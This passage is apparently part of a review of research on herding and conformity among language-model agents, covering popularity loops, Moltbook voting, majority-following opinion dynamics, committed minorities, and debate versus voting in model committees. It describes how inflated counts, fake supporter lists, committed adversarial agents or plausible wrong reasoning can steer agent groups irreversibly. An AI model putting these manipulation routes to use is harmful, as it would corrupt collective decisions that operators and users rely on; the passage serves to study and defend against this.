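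Agents who saw the counts chose 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for those who didn't. Their communities also selected fewer distinct papers, 73 instead of 90. The overall ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.953 between the two conditions. Only 11% of selections would have to move to make two communities with counts match, compared with 57% of recommendations in the song experiment. The missing limit may not be the only reason for this difference, because the model, the items and the number of choices also differed. Seeing the counts did not lead agents to more influential research. Their choices matched citation numbers slightly less well with counts (0.243) than without (0.288).

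Chance differences in early popularity still had some effect on later recommendations when agents could see the counts. If a paper was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among a community's first ten agents, it was 3.1 points more popular among the remaining 90. In communities without counts, the later advantage was only 0.2 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. Take two equally good options and suppose that a lead of 10 points in the choices so far produces a lead of $10g$ points in the next choices. On average, a lead after $m$ choices will have changed by the time there are $n$ choices according to

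$$\text{lead}_n\approx\text{lead}_m\times\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{g-1}.$$

When the gain $g$ is below 1, the lead shrinks, but more and more slowly, because each new choice is a smaller share of the total. The table starts from 30 recommendations split 20 to 10, a lead of 33 percentage points.

| Gain | Lead after 720 recommendations | Total needed to halve the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 points | 120 |
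| 0.9 | 24 points | about 31,000 |
| 1.0 | 33 points | never |
| 1.1 | 46 points | never; the lead grows |

Chupilkin's result corresponds to an average gain of about 0.6, well below the self-amplification threshold. His alternative estimates, which use the first 20 or 25 agents, give almost the same value. The 0.6 figure averages over 114 papers for a single model, so the gain for some papers could be much higher.

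Hashemi and colleagues report correlations, which aren't enough to calculate the gain. For people, *Of Songs and Men* uses the Music Lab results to estimate the strength of social influence, but in a different herding model. The worlds in Hashemi and colleagues' study may have been above the threshold, or just below it and correcting too slowly to show in a run of 720 agents. They acknowledge that a longer run might have shown correction. In practice the difference may not matter much, since few tasks give a population 31,000 chances to recover.

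Chupilkin also tested the effect of early luck by giving randomly chosen papers of middling appeal five fake selections before ten agents chose. The agents selected a paper 60% of the time with this head start and 14% without it. The effect was slightly larger for the last five agents than for the first five. Someone could deliberately inflate visible counts to give a paper a similar advantage.

A visible count does not always produce a feedback loop. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), 12 simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours. The comment started with a score of −1, 0 or +1, and all 12 readers upvoted it every time, so the final scores were 11, 12 and 13. These readers did not herd, but their votes would not distinguish a good comment from a bad one.

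### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, provides data from outside the laboratory. It works like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment on them and vote. Its feed can rank posts by score.

In the preprint *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days. More than half received no upvotes, while the top 1% of agents collected 43.5% of all upvotes. A post's upvotes were almost unrelated to its length (a correlation of 0.06) but were correlated with its number of comments (0.32). The researchers suggest a visibility loop, in which upvotes move a post up the feed, where it attracts comments and more upvotes. This is plausible, but a more interesting post would also attract both comments and upvotes without a loop, and length is a poor measure of how interesting a post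 is.

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that over the site's first 12 days, upvotes were spread far more unequally across accounts than posts were, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601 (0 means perfect equality, and values near 1 mean that a few accounts have almost everything). Accounts that joined early collected a disproportionate share of attention, but they also had more time to collect votes, so this pattern alone cannot show whether a feedback loop or the extra time was responsible.

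Other findings fit a simple popularity loop less well. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied 4.2 million posts up to October 2026. A post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. The difference persisted after they allowed for downvotes, the age of posts and the standing of authors, and they do not know what causes it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that when Moltbook's agents were asked to name influential accounts or posts, the few answers showed no shared favourites.

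Studies also disagree about whether reputation attracts followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that agents prefer to follow accounts with high karma, the site's reputation score, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers. The account with the most karma had written only four posts, and they believe it did not earn its score through activity on the site.

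Votes on Moltbook are hard to interpret. Downvotes made up about 0.3% of all votes in the longer dataset, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. The site's agents regularly download a checklist from it and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents mostly ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist, so a change in voting may reflect a change in the checklist. According to a security firm that De Marzo and colleagues cite, about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, so many accounts that seem to agree may belong to the same person.

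Moltbook has only one history, so researchers cannot compare parallel worlds as in the Music Lab. But its operator could give a random sample of new posts one extra upvote and compare their later votes with those of other posts. When Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this on a human site in 2013, the extra vote made further upvotes 32% more likely. None of these studies included such a trial on Moltbook.

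## Agent populations that follow the majority

Agents that see recommendation counts can still judge the songs or papers for themselves. In the preprint *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave their agents only the names of two opinions and a list of which one each of the other agents supported.

Each group consisted of 50 copies of one language model. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 in shuffled order, and asked which opinion it would support. Its answer replaced its old opinion. The agents gave no reasons, had no memory of earlier steps, and were not shown their own previous opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control versus gun rights, and a few were harmless, such as cats versus dogs.

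For some pairs, such as "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the outcome depended on the starting split. Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always ended up supporting self-identification when they started evenly divided. When only 15 of the 50 agents supported it at the start, some runs ended on each side, and when only five did, almost every run ended with biological sex classification. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting split. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma groups ended up supporting renewables however they were split at the start.

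De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opinion it would have rejected if its members had started evenly split. By this definition, a group that leans towards cats but ends up supporting dogs would be misaligned, although the word usually refers to a conflict with human values or intentions.

### Conformity and leaning

One formula fitted the agents' answers for almost all models and pairs. Let $m$ be the current majority, meaning the number of agents who support opinion A minus the number who support B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that the next agent picks A is

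$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)+1\right].$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. $\beta$ measures conformity, which is how strongly an agent responds to the majority. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent picks at random. $h$ is the model's own leaning, on the same scale as $m$. If $h$ is 0.1, the agent leans towards A and becomes indifferent only when B is ahead by 55% to 45%. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with any outside field.

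The table shows the chance that the next agent picks A when $\beta$ is 2.

| Share now supporting A | Weak leaning towards A (h = 0.1) | Stronger leaning (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 88% | 94% |

With the weak leaning, the tipping point is about 40% support for A. Above it, agents pick A at a higher rate than its current share of the group, so support grows. Below it, support for A shrinks to less than 4% of the group, even though every agent would pick A more often than B if it saw an even split. With the stronger leaning, support for A grows from any starting split, though slowly at first.

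### When a group can stay stuck

The boundary between these two cases follows from the formula in four steps.

1. An agent that picks A with probability $P(m)$ adds, on average, $2P(m)-1=\tanh(\beta(m+h))$ to the majority. The group comes to rest when this equals the majority it already has, so $m=\tanh(\beta(m+h))$.
2. The loop gain at a resting state is the slope of this curve there, $\beta(1-m^2)$, and the state is stable if the gain is below 1.
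3. As the leaning towards A gets stronger, the state in which the group is stuck on B becomes less stable, and it disappears when the gain reaches 1. At that point $m=-\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$.
4. Putting this value into the resting condition and solving for $h$ gives the largest leaning that a group can stay stuck against:

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

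For $\beta=1.5$, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658, so $h_c$ is 0.577 − 0.658/1.5, or about 0.14. For $\beta=2$, it is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. The last column of the table shows, for each boundary, the choice an agent would make if it saw an even split.

| Conformity (β) | Boundary (h_c) | Chance of picking A at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | no stuck state | |
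| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

A group of strong conformists can therefore keep an opinion that nearly all its members would reject if they saw an even split. In an evenly divided group with no leaning, the gain is $\beta$, so the self-amplification threshold is $\beta=1$. Near unanimity, $m^2$ is almost 1 and the gain is low, so small disturbances fade once a group has settled.

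More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers put the pairs together by hand, including three about gun rights and two about the right to die, so they are not a sample of what agents would discuss in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 mini ran with reasoning at the minimum. The reasoning models in the song experiment herded much less than the others, so the shares might be lower with more reasoning.

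To check the boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and ran ten groups per pair, starting with about 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and groups outside it returned to the side the model favoured. The runs are not a fully independent test, because the agents remember nothing and all see the same list, so a group's behaviour follows almost entirely from $P(m)$. They mainly confirm that the fitted curve is accurate near the extremes.

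$h$ was estimated from agents that saw a list of other agents' opinions, so it is not an independent baseline. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. Five versions of the introduction all gave the same S-shaped curve, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough that a pair could be inside the boundary with one version and outside it with another.

In each of three model families, the larger model tended to conform more, although the difference was pronounced in only one. This seems to contradict the song experiment, in which more capable models followed the counts less. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, since an agent with lyrics can use its ability to judge them, while an agent with only a list of opinions can use it only to read the list more accurately.

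### Influence or a shared leaning

A group in which everyone agrees may have high conformity or just a strong leaning that all its members share. De Nobili (2026) separated the two in the preprint *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. He placed copies of a model on a square grid, told each one only whether its four neighbours were in state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. From the answers he estimated

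$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=2\,(\tilde h+\tilde J k),$$

where $k$ is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, $\tilde J$ is the influence of one neighbour and $\tilde h$ is the leaning that all copies share. This is the same curve as in De Marzo and colleagues' study, with $4\tilde J$ in place of $\beta$.

The shared leaning was far stronger than the influence in all three small open models he tested. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours, with an influence of about 0.35 and a leaning of about 2.8 at the least random setting. According to the formula, an agent with four "no" neighbours would still answer "yes" 94% of the time. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, $\beta$ is 1.4 and $h$ is 2, while the boundary in $h$ for a stuck state is about 0.11. When De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", groups of Llama and of Microsoft's Phi-4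 mini lined up on the opposite state about as strongly as before, which is what a preference for the word "yes" would produce.

He calls the result "consensus by shared preference" and concludes that agreement among copies of such a model is no stronger evidence than one copy's answer. That seems right for these models. He also argues that agreement does count as evidence when influence is at least as strong as the leaning. This is harder to accept, because agents that copy their neighbours also add no outside evidence unless the neighbours have some to pass on.

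The two preprints' results conflict less than they appear to. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the less conformist models in De Marzo and colleagues' study, and De Nobili's question had no content apart from the words "yes" and "no". He found that other prompts could greatly change the balance between leaning and influence.

### Biases that appear only in a group

Agents can converge without seeing the whole group. In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a word at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent has a record of its last few meetings but no information that it belongs to a population.

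In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with 24 copies of a model choosing among ten letters. With each of the four models they tested, the copies settled on a shared letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. The scoring rewards a match on any letter, so agreement is not a fault in this game. Unexpectedly, some letters became the shared choice much more often than others, even in models whose agents showed no preference at the start.

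The researchers traced this to the agents' memories, using Llama 3.1 70B and the letters Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even choice. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so its second choice was balanced too. The third choice favored M, with a 56% chance across the likely histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped in its history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents met M, matched on it and repeated it more often.

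A test of single agents with no history would miss this bias. A test of single agents with invented histories would find it.

Critics objected that the models might be reproducing a game they had read about in training, and that it is trivial for an agent to reuse a word that worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that neither point explains why agents with no individual bias develop one as a population. Whether a harmful convention comes from memory or from reasoning may not matter much to an operator, but it does matter for prediction, because behaviour recalled from a famous game may not carry over to tasks that look different.

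Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published in the journal *PNAS*. They found three patterns in groups of 24:

- Interaction amplified a bias. Llama 3.1 70B agents began with a preference for "Mexican" over "American", and their groups agreed on "Mexican" more often than that preference alone would suggest.
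- Interaction created a bias. GPT-4o agents began neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups usually agreed on "African".
- Interaction reversed a bias. Llama agents began with a preference for "straight" over "gay", and their groups agreed on "gay".

The word a group agreed on also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi agreed on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama agreed on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same tendencies. Flint and colleagues stress that no outcome is right or wrong, since the words don't refer to anything in the game.

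### How group size changes the outcome

The result depends less on chance in larger groups. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" instead of "White".

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

When ten agents choose between two words at random, they split six to four or more unevenly about three times in four, and a lead of that size can decide the game. With ten thousand agents, chance will practically never produce such an uneven split, which leaves the small, steady bias in how agents respond to their memories. This bias always pushes in the same direction.

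The outcome became certain with just two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. The word a group settles on can also change with its size. Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested five agents would have predicted the wrong word for six.

Running 10,000 live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded each model's answer probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories and simulated the agents from that record. An earlier preprint version, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports a check of this method on one model and one word pair, with a shorter memory. The stored probabilities differed significantly from live answers in 4 of 64 cases, about what chance would produce.

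"Certain" here describes groups that start with empty memories. The preprint also calculates whether agreement on a word is stable, meaning that a large population would return to it after a small disturbance. In GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs. A population that had settled on the disfavoured word would therefore keep it and have a tipping point, even though groups starting from scratch always chose the other word. In Llama, only one word was stable for six of the pairs, and for two others, large populations often failed to agree at all.

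Group size also has an effect in De Marzo and colleagues' set-up, where every agent sees all the others. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or rose in larger groups, and the leaning tended to weaken. Both changes make it easier for a group to stay stuck. But the trend may not continue in still larger groups, because Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents who saw everyone stopped reaching agreement above a certain group size.

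### Committed minorities

Most models treat consensus as permanent once a group reaches it, as the review *The emergence of consensus* points out, yet real conventions sometimes change quickly. One explanation is a committed minority, a few members who promote an alternative and never give way. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the best-known human test, in which experimenters let ten groups agree on a name and then added committed members who made up 15% to 35% of each group. The results support a tipping point at about 25%.

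Ashery and colleagues repeated this with language models by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% in Llama 3 70B to 67% in Llama 2 70B. The favoured letter was harder to dislodge than the less favoured one. In Llama 3.1 70B, populations that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

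Both ends of this range could be too high. The Llama 3 population had 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent and the test could not have found a smaller share. For most of the models, the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group keeps its new opinion after the committed agents leave. For the gender pair, they added 35 agents that always supported the disfavoured opinion to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 left. For the pair of renewable and non-renewable energy, which lies outside the boundary, they added 225 committed agents. The ordinary agents returned to renewables as soon as the committed agents left.

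According to their abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population irreversibly. Thirty-five adversarial agents against 50 others make up 41% of the total, which few people would call small. Thirty-five was probably more than necessary, since a separate experiment on the same pair never used more than 30 and still moved the group in both directions. The researchers also state that fewer than 10% are enough in some cases.

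Their equations show when that is possible. If there are $z$ committed agents for every ordinary one, all supporting B, an ordinary agent sees a majority of $(m-z)/(1+z)$ instead of $m$. The table uses this formula to give the number of committed agents needed to turn a settled group of 50.

| Conformity and leaning | Direction of the push | Committed agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5, no leaning | either | 5 |
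| β = 2, no leaning | either | 10 |
| β = 2, h = 0.1 | against the leaning | 15 |
| β = 2, h = 0.1 | back towards the leaning | 6 |

Small numbers are therefore enough when the agents have a weak leaning and only moderate conformity. The last two rows also suggest that a stuck group is easier to free than it was to trap, provided somebody notices that it is stuck. An attacker may not need a group to influence a single agent, because each agent responds to the list it sees, and a made-up list of supporters would have the same effect.

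A committed minority may also shift a group gradually. In the preprint *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents that exchanged written reasons and placed themselves on a scale from −2 to 2. Up to ten committed agents always stayed at 2. On AI safety regulation, the others moved by an average of 0.02 points with no committed agents, 0.25 with two, 0.68 with four, 1.20 with six and 1.49 with ten. The increase is steep but has no clear threshold. However, these are averages over 15 runs, so some runs could have shifted suddenly while others did not.

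On the other three topics, the agents moved 0.66 to 0.78 points towards the committed agents' side even with no committed agents present. The model already leaned that way, and nobody tested a minority pushing in the opposite direction, so the results for those topics probably overstate what a minority could achieve against a model's leaning.

### Why no single safe number follows

The shares in these experiments are too far apart to combine into a rule.

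| Experiment | Committed share of everyone present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, weaker letter | 2% | group converted |
| Berjawi and colleagues, AI safety regulation | 20% | others moved three quarters of the way |
| Human naming experiment | about 25% | tipping point |
| De Marzo and colleagues, gender pair | 41% | group converted and stayed converted |
| Ashery and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 67% | needed for conversion |
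| De Marzo and colleagues, energy pair | 82% | group went back afterwards |

A limit of 10% on agents from any one outside source would have been pointless in the first case and far stricter than necessary in the last. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, the critical share depends on $\beta$ and $h$, which depend on the language model, the question, the wording and the group size. An operator could estimate $\beta$ and $h$ by showing one agent many invented lists with different majorities, but would have to repeat the test whenever any of these conditions changed. No group size is safe either, because chance early responses can decide the outcome in a small group, while a large group reliably follows any bias in its members' responses.

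The formula also assumes that there are only two options. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, an agent could not abstain or propose a compromise, and if it gave any other answer, it kept its old opinion. Even an agent that would otherwise have expressed doubt counted as a full vote for one side. In the naming game, populations also agreed when they had 10 or 26 letters to choose from, so convergence does not require a binary choice. But the tipping points all come from two-option tests, except in Berjawi and colleagues' work, which used a five-step scale.

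Every ordinary agent in a group was also a copy of the same model. In a group of different models, agents with low conformity could resist the majority and act as a committed minority for either opinion. Mixing models would not necessarily cancel their leanings. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in similar directions across the 100 opinion pairs, especially models from the same family. Every agent could also meet or see every other agent. In a network with separate clusters, an opinion might survive as a local majority even if it would have died out in a fully connected group.

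The agents in these experiments could not look anything up. In the formula, reliable evidence for A would act like a stronger leaning towards A, and enough of it would push $h$ past the boundary and free a group stuck on B. With $\beta$ at 2, a group with a leaning of 0.1 would need evidence worth another 0.17. The experiments did not test whether real agents give evidence that much weight when 49 others disagree.

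## Committees of models that debate and vote

The agents that followed majorities saw what others had chosen but not why. Agents in a debating committee also exchange reasons, and developers hope that good arguments will correct bad answers.

Suppose a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A developer asks five copies of a model whether it ends up higher, lower or the same. The debate has four steps:

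1. Each copy answers privately. Three answer "lower", which is right, and two answer "the same".
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning.
3. Each copy answers again. Some systems repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. The committee adopts the most common answer.

A vote right after step 1 would have given the right answer by three to two. If one of the three correct models then switches its answer in response to the argument that the two changes cancel out, the committee gets the question wrong. If one of the two incorrect models instead works through an example (100 becomes 120, then 96), the correct majority grows to four.

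All five copies might also answer "the same" in step 1, and then the discussion contains no right answer to adopt. Voting before the discussion protects a committee from errors that spread through talk, but not from errors its members already share. Either kind of error can produce a unanimous wrong answer, so an operator needs a record of the private answers to tell which occurred.

Discussion can also bring out a leaning that copies of the same model share. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues assigned starting opinions to 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had them discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached consensus, but their final opinion depended little on their starting ones. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing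 veganism drifted in favour. A standard model in which agents average their neighbours' opinions predicted the speed of convergence well, but it predicted the final position (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

### How many votes a committee has

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them provide fewer than five independent opinions. By the earlier formula for correlated reports, $n$ voters with an error correlation of $r$ count as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones.

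| Error correlation (r) | 5 voters | 10 voters | 50 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In a committee of five, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3 helps more than adding any number of further copies.

The effective number measures how much a vote fluctuates by chance, not how often it is right. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two answers 60% of the time on some questions and 40% of the time on others. On the easier questions, a vote of five samples is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. On the harder ones, the figures are 32% and 2%, so more voters make the committee less accurate. If half of the questions are of each kind, the error correlation is only 0.04, yet no number of voters raises overall accuracy above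 50%.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough vote will almost always select it, even if each agent gives it less than half of the time.

### Diversity scores

A diversity score can be computed from the text of the answers alone, whereas measuring $r$ requires questions with known answers. The score uses the similarity between each pair of answers to measure how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. A program called an encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

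The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ answers. Dividing the table by $n$ and taking its eigenvalues gives $n$ shares $p_j$ that add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big).$$

Effective rank uses the same formula, but its shares come from the singular values of the encoded answers. When the encoded answers all have the same geometric length, these shares are proportional to the square roots of the Vendi shares, so effective rank gives more weight to small differences between answers. Both scores are 1 for identical answers and $n$ for answers with no similarity, but they can differ considerably in between, as the table shows for three equally similar answers.

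| Similarity of each pair | Effective rank | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| 0.888 | 2.22 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is close to a measured case. The preprint *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested three copies of Qwen2.5-14B on 100 school maths problems, giving each copy a different role (a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert). The mean similarity of their reasoning was 0.888. The effective rank was 2.17 out of 3, which the preprint interprets as the diversity of roughly two independent agents. The Vendi score for the same similarity would be only about 1.4.

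Neither score measures how many independent votes the committee had. Two solutions to the same problem share numbers and vocabulary even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the similarity of 0.888 is not an estimate of $r$. Both scores also depend on the encoder; a different one raised the similarity to 0.908 and lowered the effective rank to 2.09. A diversity score is more useful for comparing committees on the same questions with the same encoder than for counting independent votes.

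### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

According to *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu's 2024 theory of shared errors shows that a majority that is wrong because of shared misconceptions can suppress a correct minority during debate.

Choi and colleagues model a more neutral process. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability that, on average, equals its share of the total count. For every committee answer the agent receives, including its own, it adds one to that answer's count.

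Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of them are right, which makes its counts 6 and 4, still 60%. If four are right, its belief rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. These changes cancel out on average, so debate does not change the expected belief in the right answer, a property that makes the process a martingale.

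The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so an answer backed by a correct argument has the same influence as a guess. It also assumes that an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is. An extension covers mixed groups by tracking a group-wide measure instead. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, and only experiments can show whether real debates are like that.

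Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate then brings them all to the same answer without changing their individual accuracy, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%.

Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting in committees of five on seven tests. The table shows average accuracy, and the debate figures use the best of nine debate arrangements for each model.

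| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between voting and debate. On that test, Qwen scored 99% by voting and 76% with the debate arrangement in the table. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.4% with that arrangement and 73.2% by voting. For Llama, voting still led when the arithmetic test was excluded, by 69.7% to 67.4%.

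The researchers also used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. This raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%, but a real committee has no answer key. Two practical substitutes, which steered agents towards the previous round's majority, reached about 76.3% after two rounds, slightly below the plain vote.

### Separating persuasion from conformity

An agent may move towards an answer because others hold it (conformity) or because of the reasons they give (persuasion). It may also change its answer just because someone asks it again. The preprint *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these three causes.

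Five GPT-4o agents privately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on 1,040 of them. The researchers asked every agent those 1,040 questions again under three separate conditions, each time starting from the agent's first answer. The agent either reconsidered alone, saw the other agents' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. In 37.0% of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without the reasoning.

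The table assigns each change to the least information that produced it.

| What the agent saw | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Counting every changed answer as conformity would include many changes that happen without social influence. The 29.3% figure may still be too high, because an agent that keeps its answer once might change it by chance the next time. In a check on harder science questions, identical private requests produced different answers in 22.4% of pairs.

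The last row is the least encouraging for debate because, when reasoning alone changed an agent's mind, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

In a further experiment, the researchers planted one wrong answer and varied the text accompanying it. They used cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary debate.

| Text with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
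|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| General remarks that solve nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% |

Empty remarks made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. Plausible but wrong reasoning was the most effective way to mislead both models and a third, Qwen3-Plus. An agent that changes its answer because of an argument may therefore be no more likely to be right than one that follows the majority.

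Hao and colleagues then looked at the final votes on all 4,900 questions.

| Procedure before the vote | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no vote | 75.13% | 700 |
| Private answers only | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Agents see others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full debate was as accurate as private reconsideration but used 57% more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, a rough measure of cost). It corrected 107 majority answers that were wrong after private reconsideration, but made another 107 wrong that had been right. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after full debate, but this did not change the overall accuracy of the majority votes.

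Of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49.2% could not learn the right answer from their committee because no other member had it, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. The committees consisted of copies of one older model and debated for a single round, so a newer model or a longer debate might do better.

### Whether agents are easier to mislead than to correct

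In the preprint *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) ran a simpler test on four small open models. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers without reasons, and answered again. The peers were unanimously right, unanimously wrong or mixed. Across all four models, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9% when all the peers were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were mixed and 51.5% when all the peers were right.

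The preprint takes its title from the rises of 47 and 19 percentage points, but both are measured from a mixed condition in which the right answer already had the most support. Three peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Moving from there to six right answers is a smaller step than moving to six identical wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed, then all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed, then all right |
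|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1%, 95.5% | 55.6%, 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7%, 61.3% | 24.4%, 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5%, 18.4% | 3.2%, 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8%, 79.6% | 44.0%, 59.0% |

Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Mistral's rise was larger for corrections. Qu and colleagues point out that questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, which makes correction more difficult for reasons unrelated to peer pressure.

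Hao and colleagues found the opposite tendency with real peers. After they adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents corrected 33.1% of their wrong answers when at least one peer was right, and abandoned 24.4% of their right answers. Both results can hold because a simulated group can be unanimously wrong on a question the model usually gets right, which will seldom happen among real copies of that model.

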